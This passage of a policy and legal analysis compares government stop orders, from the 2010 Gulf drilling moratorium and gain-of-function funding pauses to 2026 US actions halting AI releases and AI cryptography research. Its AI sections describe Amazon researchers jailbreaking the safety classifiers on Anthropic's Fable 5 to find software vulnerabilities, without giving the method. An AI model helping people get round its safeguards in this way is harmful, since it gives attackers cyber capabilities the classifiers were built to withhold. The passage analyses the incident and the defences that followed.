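Joseph Mason, a finance professor at Louisiana State University, had put the loss at 8,169 Gulf jobs that July in *The Economic Cost of a Moratorium* (2010). He wrote it for the American Energy Alliance, an advocacy group that opposed the halt, according to the Pelican Institute's *New Study Demonstrates Severity of Moratorium Impact*. In September he raised the figure to 19,536 and criticised the government for using undisclosed survey methods, as API, the oil industry's lobby, reported in *New Study* (2010). But dividing the government's $1.8 billion by its $92,136 also gives 19,536. Mason seems to have accepted the result of the survey he criticised and left out only the reduction.

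Some reduction in the estimated job losses was reasonable. The earlier, higher estimates had mostly assumed that nearly all the rig workers would lose their jobs, but 41 of the 46 rigs were still in the Gulf on 10 September. Employment in the five Louisiana parishes most dependent on drilling rose by 0.7 per cent between April and July. In three states, only 820 people claiming unemployment benefit blamed the moratorium. These figures exclude the self-employed, however, and the clean-up may have hidden losses among small suppliers. The economists admitted that they did not know precisely how large the reduction should be.

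Their bigger mistake was to expect most of the jobs to return when drilling resumed. The companies had told them that they could not keep idle crews through a longer halt, and permits then stayed scarce into 2011.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of the law on halting AI systems, cites the highest estimate of job losses, roughly 60,000, from Hale's *The Moratorium and the Damage Done* (2018). It reports that Hale also put the fall in deepwater permits at about 71 per cent, and adds that rigs left the Gulf and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. By the government's ratio of jobs to spending, losing 60,000 jobs would require a $5.5 billion fall in spending, but all 46 rigs together would have spent only $4.8 billion in six months. The estimate therefore cannot describe the six-month halt alone unless each lost dollar eliminated far more jobs than the government assumed. It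 is more plausible as an estimate of all job losses after the spill, but it would then include losses that new safety rules and nervous companies would have caused without any moratorium.

Politicians often presented forecasts of job losses as counts of jobs already lost. In October 2010 Representative Steve Scalise said that the moratorium had already cost Louisiana 12,000 jobs. The Lens' *"Devastation" from moratorium was as real as the Rapture* (2011) pointed out that this number was an estimate. Another figure in circulation, more than 400,000, was Mason's worst case for a permanent ban on offshore drilling (E&P Magazine (2010)).

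### The record a general stop needs

Feldman's objections suggest that before an American agency stops a whole industry, it should name in writing the hazard that the operators share and give evidence that those without an accident share it too. The stop should cover the operations that pose that hazard and last as long as the work that has to be done in the meantime. The agency should also say which narrower measures it considered and why they would not be enough. Hesse's highest administrative court later faulted the order closing the Biblis reactors partly because the state had not shown that the legal conditions for a stop were met. Salazar's second order did everything Feldman's objections suggest, but no judge ruled on it, so nobody knows whether it would have survived a court challenge.

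The first order was thinly justified, but there was a case for letting it stand. The law requires a threat of serious harm, not proof that each rig is dangerous. Feldman faulted the department because "no one yet fully knows why" the rig had failed. But when the cause is unknown, inspecting rigs one at a time cannot clear them, because inspectors do not know what to look for. Wrongly continuing to drill could kill people and ruin a coastline, whereas most of the money lost to an unnecessary pause could be recovered. About a third of the Gulf was already closed to fishing, and *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, from the environmental law group Earthjustice, argued that jobs outside the oil industry were also at risk.

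Salazar overstated this argument when he called it self-evident that the spill's costs outweighed those of the halt, because he treated a second disaster as certain. BP eventually estimated that the spill cost it about $65 billion. If the halt led to $1.8 billion in lost spending, it would break even by preventing a 3 per cent chance of another such spill. Companies had drilled in deep water on a large scale for about 12 years and had one disaster of this size, which suggests a chance of about 4 per cent in any six months. A rate based on one event is little better than a guess, and lost spending is only a rough measure of harm. Still, the decision looks close enough that officials could reasonably have made it either way, and judges are supposed to leave such decisions to the agency.

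A court can defer to an agency on whether to stop an activity without deferring on everything else. Not knowing an accident's cause could justify stopping almost any similar activity until the investigation ends, so an agency that relies on this reason should have to explain its choice of which activities to stop and for how long. The department could have explained both in May, when it already had most of the evidence. A court can also leave an order in force for a few weeks while the agency writes a better explanation. That would have made Salazar justify the halt without allowing the rigs to restart while BP's well was still leaking.

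## The funding pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen in ways that may make it more transmissible or more harmful. Virologists do it to learn which changes would make an animal virus a threat to people, but an altered virus could escape. Flu researchers voluntarily paused some of this work in 2012, and the US government paused more of it in 2014 and again in 2025. The government did so by withholding its funding, because it had no power over these experiments comparable to the statute that let the Interior Department order rigs to stop drilling.

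### The researchers' own moratorium

In 2011 two laboratories announced that they had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. H5N1 rarely infects people, but more than half of those with confirmed infections had died.

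In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers said they would stop such experiments for 60 days to give governments time to discuss them. The halt lasted about a year, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. The researchers ended it in January 2013 but told colleagues in countries that had not yet set rules, including the United States, to keep waiting. The American rules came out a month later, as Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reported. Nobody could have enforced this moratorium. It covered one virus and one kind of experiment, so a few dozen people could agree on it far more easily than all virologists could have agreed on a wider one.

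### No new money, October 2014

In the summer of 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, admitted that its laboratories might have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax. The laboratories had also shipped a milder flu virus contaminated with H5N1. On 17 October the White House announced that the government would release no new money for gain-of-function research on influenza or on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe lung diseases.

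Burki pointed out that none of the widely publicised accidents that year had involved gain-of-function experiments. The pause did not address how the CDC handled anthrax, for example. The accidents were still relevant because they showed that people in well-equipped government laboratories make serious mistakes, and a mistake with an enhanced flu virus could kill far more people.

The U.S. government (2014) applied the pause to projects "reasonably anticipated" to make one of the three viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them through the air. Researchers could still study natural strains, isolated genes and computer models. The head of a funding agency could exempt work urgently needed to protect public health or national security.

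Withholding money was the quickest way to pause the research, because an agency can refuse to fund a project without a new law, a hearing or proof that the experiment is dangerous. NIH, the medical research agency, usually pays its grants in yearly instalments, so it could also stop funding projects already under way when their next payment came due. Until then it had less control. In answers published that November, the U.S. government (2014) said it had stopped the affected work under contracts but was relying on grant holders to pause voluntarily. It also asked researchers without federal funding to pause, but could not compel them.

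The funding pause also affected research outside the United States. It held up approved proposals by Fouchier, whose laboratory was Dutch, for work on two families of bird flu, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

NIH first wrote to the leaders of 18 projects. Its director, Francis Collins, told reporters that 21 projects were paused in all and that 10 of those later received exemptions. The original definition was probably too broad, since nearly half the projects passed a test of urgent necessity. It covered some work on MERS, for example. Ordinary mice do not fall ill with MERS, so researchers had to adapt the virus to mice before they could test vaccines and drugs in them. This brought the work under the pause because it made the virus more harmful to a mammal, though not necessarily more dangerous to people. Several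 of the exemptions went to work of this kind.

### Thirty-eight months of deliberation

The government expected to need six months to get advice and three to write a policy, but the process took 38 months. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits and completed its recommendations in mid-2016, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*.

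Gryphon Scientific, the consulting firm that wrote the assessment, compared enhanced viruses with their natural strains and estimated how much worse an accident or theft would be. It could not estimate how often accidents would happen, because the data on human error in laboratories were too poor. The board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, the work likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Officials could use the assessment to rank experiments by risk, but not to decide whether the riskiest ones were acceptable.

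On 19 December 2017 NIH lifted the pause, and its parent department adopted a framework for reviewing this narrower class of work before funding it. Under the framework's eight criteria, reviewers had to find, among other things, that the laboratory could do the work safely, that the potential benefits justified the risks, and that no safer method would answer the question equally well.

Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had long campaigned for tighter controls, thought the last of these criteria would never exclude anything. Only the dangerous experiment can show with certainty, for example, whether a particular bird flu strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets. He thought the answer was worth little, since every strain in nature is different. Tom Inglesby, who directed a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University, would have kept the pause until the government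 could show that the framework worked. By early 2023 the department had reviewed only a handful of projects. That could mean that very little research was dangerous, or that funding agencies were referring too few projects for review.

### What counts as dangerous

| Year | Work covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals | Researchers stopped voluntarily |
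| 2014 | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals | No new federal money |
| 2017 | Enhancing any pathogen likely to spread widely and cause severe disease | Review before funding |
| 2026 | Changing any biological agent in one of seven ways, if serious harm to society could follow | Ban, or review in less certain cases |

All these definitions depend on what an experiment is likely to produce, but researchers do experiments because they do not know the result. In 2016 NIH asked EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, whether the pause applied to its grant for research on bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. EcoHealth argued that the hybrid viruses it planned to make were unlikely to be more dangerous than the originals. NIH agreed, provided that EcoHealth reported any unexpectedly strong viral growth. In 2021 NIH disclosed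 that mice infected with one hybrid had become sicker than those infected with the original virus. It said that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH also said that the viruses in the study were too distantly related to the one that causes Covid-19 to have been its source. The case shows that the pause relied heavily on forecasts by the people who wanted to do the work.

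The pandemic also showed that a definition built around high fatality could miss a virus like the one that causes Covid-19, which kills a small share of the people it infects. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the biosecurity board was considering a wider scope for this reason. The government adopted a broader review policy in May 2024 and gave universities a year to prepare.

### The 2025 order and the late policy

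That policy never took effect. President Donald Trump signed an order replacing it on 5 May 2025, one day before it was due to start, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In the order, published in the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the administration blamed its predecessor for weak oversight; it was not responding to a new accident. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran and suspended such funding in the United States until a new policy was ready. The White House science office had 120 days to produce one.

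In June NIH began terminating the foreign projects and suspending the others. Reardon reported for *Science* that NIH paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Scientists don't usually consider tuberculosis a pandemic threat, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. One likely explanation is that the order's definition includes making a pathogen resistant to treatment, and tuberculosis researchers often study resistant strains to learn how drugs fail. Other suspended projects examined antibodies and did not use pathogens directly.

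The new policy was due in early September 2025 but appeared on 20 July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that has a "substantial risk" of producing any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment, a wider host range and the revival of an extinct pathogen. The ban also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules.

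If an experiment only "could potentially" have such a result, a new independent body must review it first. The policy describes that potential as a "non-trivial likelihood" in experts' judgment, but does not explain where a non-trivial risk becomes a substantial one. Researchers who get an unexpected dangerous result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise or report it can lose their federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years.

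Lipsitch, by then at Stanford, said the policy could be applied in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the government meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, defended the outside review body, arguing that funding agencies should not grade their own work. His argument addresses a weakness of the earlier system, in which NIH decided whether its own grants needed review.

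The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including designing new biological agents by computer, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The White House will instead convene a group to monitor how AI is used in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

Under the new policy, the suspended projects stay paused until NIH has issued its own instructions and the review body exists, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). One section of the policy gave agencies until 17 November to issue instructions, and another gave them until mid-January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, which has entries up to 16 November 2026, lists no such instructions from NIH and describes the projects as still paused, 17 months after the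 suspension began.

In both government pauses, research could restart only after officials completed a task. A company under a clinical hold can answer the FDA's objections and get a decision within 30 days, but a virologist with a suspended grant could do little except request an exemption or wait. Officials faced no penalty for being late, which probably helps explain why both policies overran so badly.

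### Delay, displacement and safety

Most of what is known about the pause's effects comes from researchers' own accounts. Eleven of the 21 projects paused in 2014 got no exemption, and some influenza and MERS studies were still waiting when the pause ended, according to Discover. Paul Duprex, a microbiologist then at Boston University, told CIDRAP that colleagues had been left in limbo and had spent much time justifying their work. Because of the pause, some research moved to a safer method that gave a less complete answer. Kawaoka's laboratory used a system without live virus to identify mutations that help bird flu copy itself in mammalian cells, and planned to test them in whole viruses once the pause was over.

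There is little evidence that work moved abroad or to private funders, but such moves would have been hard to detect. The government kept no register of privately funded experiments. One example came to light in 2022, years after the first pause. Boston University researchers had combined the original Covid virus with the Omicron variant's spike protein. The university said it had paid for the experiments itself and did not have to clear them with NIH. Under the 2026 policy, institutions that take federal money for life sciences must report such work even when someone else pays for it. The government acknowledged in a footnote that it would need new legislation to stop all of it.

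Supporters of a pause point to how large the disaster could be. In 2014 Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that each year of work on a transmissible, virulent flu virus in one high-security laboratory carried between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier estimated a far lower risk for his own laboratory, which vaccinated its staff and took extra precautions. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates, stopping 11 projects for 38 months would have removed between a 0.35 and a 3.5 per cent chance of a pandemic. The real reduction must have been much smaller, because few of those projects aimed to make a virus of that kind. But a pandemic can kill millions, so even a reduction of one in several thousand might justify delaying 11 projects.

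Defenders of the research argue that viruses acquire these mutations in nature anyway, and that scientists who have already studied them can recognise a dangerous strain sooner and prepare vaccines. Martonicz (2026), in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, reports experts' warnings that restricting carefully regulated research could leave countries less prepared. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Lipsitch, however, had argued in 2017 that the experiments had done almost nothing to improve preparedness. Neither side has measured the benefit, which probably varies greatly between experiments. The mouse-adapted MERS virus was clearly useful for testing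 vaccines, whereas the ferret experiments provided information about particular strains that might never appear in nature.

The 2014 pause was defensible for the few experiments that could have created a pandemic virus, but it should have excluded the MERS mouse work from the start. The 2025 suspension is harder to justify. A stricter review system was due to take effect the next day, but the government replaced it with a freeze that mostly affected tuberculosis research.

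Neither pause can be shown to have made laboratories safer. A suspended experiment cannot cause an accident, but the mistakes of 2014 happened during routine handling, which neither pause covered. In August 2026, NIH proposed a broader remedy, a biosafety policy that would extend its rules from genetically altered material to all biohazards. The policy is still a draft, and the NIH (2026) notice invited comments until 19 October.

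## US government orders and requests to stop AI work in 2026

The US government could pause virus research because it funded much of it, but it does not fund the training of frontier AI models, those at or near the highest level of capability. Congress has also not given any agency a specific power to stop the companies that train them. Officials still stopped or delayed AI work three times in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI developer Anthropic withdraw its two newest models. Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model. By the autumn the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's eavesdropping and code-breaking agency, had asked several developers to pause research into breaking encryption with AI.

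### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on Tuesday 9 June. Both were versions of one underlying system that could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly all human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that could help an attacker. A jailbreak is a way round such safeguards.

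Anthropic and the administration were already at odds. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after the two failed to agree on whether the military could use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a second dispute, over who could use Mythos. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The NSA was urging the administration to impose emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

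The trigger was a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards that let them use the model to identify software vulnerabilities. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Jassy also stressed that he was worried about every frontier developer's models, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning. Nolan (2026) lists reported fears of unauthorised Chinese access among the causes.

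The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company got on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. Both sides agree that Anthropic did not comply at that stage.

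Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes the text, which Bloomberg obtained. "Until further notice", Anthropic needed an individual licence before exporting either model to any country or making it available to any foreign person, wherever that person was. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. Lutnick seems to have intended this. He reportedly replied "That's the point" when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him that evening that the company could not keep the model available under these terms.

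The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models, which made it harder for the company to work on the problem. The organisations using Mythos to repair their software also lost access to it, although nobody had reported a jailbreak of Mythos. Most federal agencies were less affected, because the administration had already told them to stop using Anthropic's products during the Pentagon dispute. But about six Anthropic engineers had been helping the NSA put Mythos to use, according to a Financial Times report cited in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Anthropic announced the withdrawal for all customers, with no exception for the government.

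### How dangerous was the flaw?

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak would make a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had revealed a few minor, already known flaws. It argued that withdrawing models over such a finding would halt nearly all new releases if the government treated every developer the same way. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

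Anthropic later tested the claim by giving the same task to other models, and reported that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. An administration official gave Axios a different reason for singling out Anthropic: no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos.

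The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of what Amazon's researchers had shown, though nearly all of it comes from Anthropic or people it consulted. The government has not published its own assessment. Officials could reasonably have worried that a technique that defeated a safeguard on an easy task might also work on a dangerous one. That was a reason to investigate quickly, and perhaps to restrict Fable in the meantime, but a much weaker reason to cut off Mythos, which only organisations chosen for defensive work could use.

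Officials also complained to Axios that Anthropic had failed to honour an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that President Trump had signed ten days earlier (*They screwed us*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. Perez points out that the order states that it does not authorise compulsory approval of new models, so Anthropic probably broke no legal duty under it by releasing Fable.

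### Export controls as a stop order

A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but the government did not publish it or explain its legal basis. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the likely basis. The Act's regulations cover technology as well as goods, and they treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on one company immediately by letter, without first publishing a proposed rule and taking comments. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

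It is hard to say what Anthropic was exporting. The clearest candidate is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that anyone with enough computing power could use to run a copy. But Fable's users only sent requests to Anthropic's computers and got answers back. They never received the weights, so a control on weights would mostly have affected the company's foreign staff.

Officials could instead treat some of the model's answers as exports, because the regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items such as tools for cyberattacks. To justify banning all foreign use on that basis, they would have to show that Anthropic's filters were unreliable, which the two sides disputed. Third, officials could treat any remote use of the model as an export. Export law has not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software over the internet, but in January 2026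 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend it to them.

Lutnick's letter apparently relied on section 744.22 of the regulations, which concerns military intelligence users in China, Russia and some other countries. thezvi doubted that this section could support a ban on every foreigner in every country. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He also raised the First Amendment, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

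No court ruled on any of this, because Anthropic complied and negotiated. It would have had a harder time in court than the companies that challenged the 2010 drilling moratorium, because the 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the usual rules that let judges require an agency to explain its decisions. Anthropic could still have raised constitutional objections, but it would have been suing an administration whose goodwill it needed for every later release.

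### The staged return

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks reached an impasse two days later. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer knows how to build. The only alternative the letter offered was to apply for licences.

The government eventually accepted much less. On 26 June it allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic reopened Fable to users worldwide on 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier that stopped the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account,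 considered both extremely strong.

If Amazon's finding was as serious as Sacks said, blocking one technique was a weak remedy, because users might find other techniques. If the finding was minor, the remedy was adequate but the shutdown was disproportionate. The government may have cared more about the other half of the settlement, in which Anthropic promised it earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, computing power for government research and prompt reports of serious jailbreaks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

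Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way of scoring jailbreaks. The draft has four measures:

- how far the technique takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone else could find it

Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first measure if weaker models really could do the same work. A scale like this could have given both sides something definite to argue about on 12 June. But someone would still have to decide what score is too high, and the companies drafting the scale sell the models it would apply to.

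### The request to OpenAI

By 26 June, while it was still restricting Anthropic, the administration had also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 because of cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI complied under protest, according to Perez, and made the model generally available on 9 July.

The administration made this request without issuing an order. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements to let a Commerce Department institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their models. Google, Microsoft and xAI had accepted similar arrangements by May 2026. These agreements are voluntary, and OpenAI could legally have released GPT-5.6 to everyone.

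OpenAI had good reason to comply. Earlier in June the same department had shut down Anthropic's best models within hours of a refusal. Someone familiar with that decision told Axios that it amounted to a licensing regime and that companies would no longer defy the White House. OpenAI agreed to a request it could have refused, as Chubu Electric did at Hamaoka and Sarepta did with Elevidys, although it might have accepted a short delay even if Anthropic's models had not been shut down.

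The request also shows how quickly the administration changed its standard. In mid-June an official had told Axios that the government did not consider other developers' models a national security threat. The government did not publish the finding that changed its mind about GPT-5.6 or the reason it was satisfied two weeks later.

### The NSA and cryptography research

Encryption protects payments, messages and government secrets by relying on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. Future quantum computers may solve some of these problems, so mathematicians have designed new encryption methods, known as post-quantum cryptography, that rely on different ones. In 2026, AI models began to find weaknesses in the older methods without a quantum computer.

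In private talks that began in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google warned the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress on this mathematics than expected. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that they had not broken the encryption but thought they might be able to with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work, because the companies are responsible for their own security.

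On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, but said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They may not conflict, because a weakness can be serious in the coming years even if most attackers cannot exploit it today. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat.

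On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had made the request to OpenAI and Anthropic several weeks earlier. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the article as saying that the agency asked them to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with it. By this account, the NSA wanted to take control of the research as much as to end it.

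### The joint statement of 5 December

Two days later the companies answered in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published. They confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some internet encryption while testing unreleased models. They said they had reported the findings promptly and consulted officials on what to disclose and when. They also said that the post-quantum standards were unaffected and that they would adopt those standards in their own systems by mid-2027, several years sooner than planned. According to the statement, they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

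The companies did not mention a pause or a request from the NSA, or name the weak algorithms. They wrote in the present tense that they test what their models can do in cryptography, because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. The statement does not contradict the reports of a pause, since a company can test a finished model without trying to extend what it finds, but a reader could easily have concluded that the research was continuing.

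Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, distinguishes these weaknesses from the ones in Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new standards. Anthropic published those papers shortly before the statement, so if it had paused, the pause did not stop it from publishing some cryptographic work.

### Who paused, and what may follow

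The reports of 6 December differ on whether the companies complied. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all of them had paused. Reuters, in a story carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two people familiar with the matter who said that all three had. Google had almost stopped its cryptography research in November, and one of the two sources said that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October. The Reuters account is more specific and so more persuasive, but its sources are anonymous, and Google, Anthropic and the NSA did not comment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came close to confirming the arrangement on a podcast that day, when he said the government was right to decide how companies do such sensitive work and who sees the results.

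VandeHei also reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" during private reviews before release. He did not name the models, so GPT-5.6 may be one of them. If the report is right, there have been more interventions than the three known ones, and outsiders cannot tell how often the government stops a model or why. VandeHei compared this to a secret regulatory regime but thought the NSA's approach was smart.

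The NSA is now considering lasting restrictions, according to Reuters. People in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and the agency might see any important finding first. Developers would also have to limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses. The NSA has shown the proposals to the companies. Reuters could not find out whether they would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. A clearance rule would be the tightest American restriction on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the export of strong encryption.

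Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort was doomed because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. One of the anonymous sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months of work and that, by some estimates, Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If that estimate holds for cryptography, the pause has already used up most of the American lead. The other source said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own results if the government classified them.

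The case for the pause depends on which encryption the companies would be attacking. Once the government has told everyone to abandon the older methods, finding more ways to break them adds little to defence and creates attack methods worth stealing. But banks and governments are about to rely on the new standards for decades, and cryptographers trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it. A pause that kept the best American models from testing the new standards could leave a weakness for someone else to find. The published reports do not show whether the NSA drew this distinction.

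| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | AI cryptography research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
| Trigger | Amazon's report of a jailbreak | Cybersecurity concerns, no details published | The developers' own discoveries |
| First mover | Commerce Department, after Anthropic declined to act | The administration | The developers reported, then the NSA asked for a pause |
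| Legal basis | Export controls, letter not published | Voluntary testing agreements | None made public |
| Restart condition | A licence; in practice, a new classifier and promises of cooperation | None made public | None made public |
| Length | 18 days | About two weeks | Two months or less by 6 December |

Only the NSA's request went to several developers at once, and it covered a single line of research, so all three companies could go on training and releasing models. Of the three orders and requests, the NSA's also has the least definite end. A new classifier could settle the dispute over Fable, but the danger from broken encryption will fade only as the rest of the world replaces that encryption. The two companies aim to replace it in their own systems by mid-2027, and most organisations will probably take longer.

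### A power without rules

Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, thought the legal authority for the June directive was at least plausible, but he objected that officials could switch a model off without any standard for when to do so. They did not have to say how dangerous a model must be, prove that it was that dangerous, or treat similar models alike. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the action against Anthropic, which he had already expelled from the Pentagon. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic lost its models because of Amazon's report or because of hostility toward the company.

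Rozenshtein concluded that Congress should set standards and a defined process, and several bills would now create a statutory power. Amodei had asked for something similar days before the letter arrived, including third-party assessments and protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein's June criticism applies more strongly to the later requests. Anthropic had a letter that its lawyers could read, whereas a company that agrees to a private request has no order to appeal, and its customers may never learn that the government asked.

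The FAA's emergency order grounding the 737 MAX shows that a regulator can halt an activity quickly and still follow rules, since the agency published its reasons and airlines could challenge them in court.

### The case for speed and secrecy

An attacker can use an online model within minutes of its release, and a public warning that officials were about to withdraw it would encourage people to use it while they could. Wrongly withdrawing a model for a day loses its developer some money and disrupts its customers' work. A successful attack on banks or power grids could do far more harm, so officials with credible evidence of this danger should not have to wait for a full investigation. This argument supports a short shutdown on 12 June, even if the evidence later proved thin, but it does not explain why the controls lasted 18 days when Anthropic could reproduce the reported results with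 other models.

Secrecy is easier to justify in cryptography than it was with Fable. Announcing that an algorithm is weak shows other researchers where to look, and publishing the method could expose every system that still uses the algorithm. The NSA and the companies had good reason to keep quiet while they worked out what to tell the public. But for months, the people who depended on the encryption did not know they should replace it. VandeHei reported that the eventual warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

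The NSA is also an awkward choice to decide what stays secret. It protects American communications, but it also breaks other countries' codes, which is easier when weaknesses are undisclosed. A right to see every important discovery first would help it do both. Japan's nuclear regulator and the American offshore drilling regulator had comparable conflicts of interest before their governments reorganised them. Excluding the NSA would be foolish because no other agency can match its technical skills, but another body could decide how long a finding stays secret.

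Officials can keep evidence secret and still submit their decisions to review. American judges already examine classified evidence in closed sessions. In June, a judge could have compared Amazon's report with Lutnick's letter without publishing either.

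## How the cases compare

Thirteen of the stops, in order of date, varied widely in how quickly they came and how long they lasted:

| Stop | Trigger | Time from trigger to stop | First mover | Legal instrument | Share stopped | Restart condition | Length |
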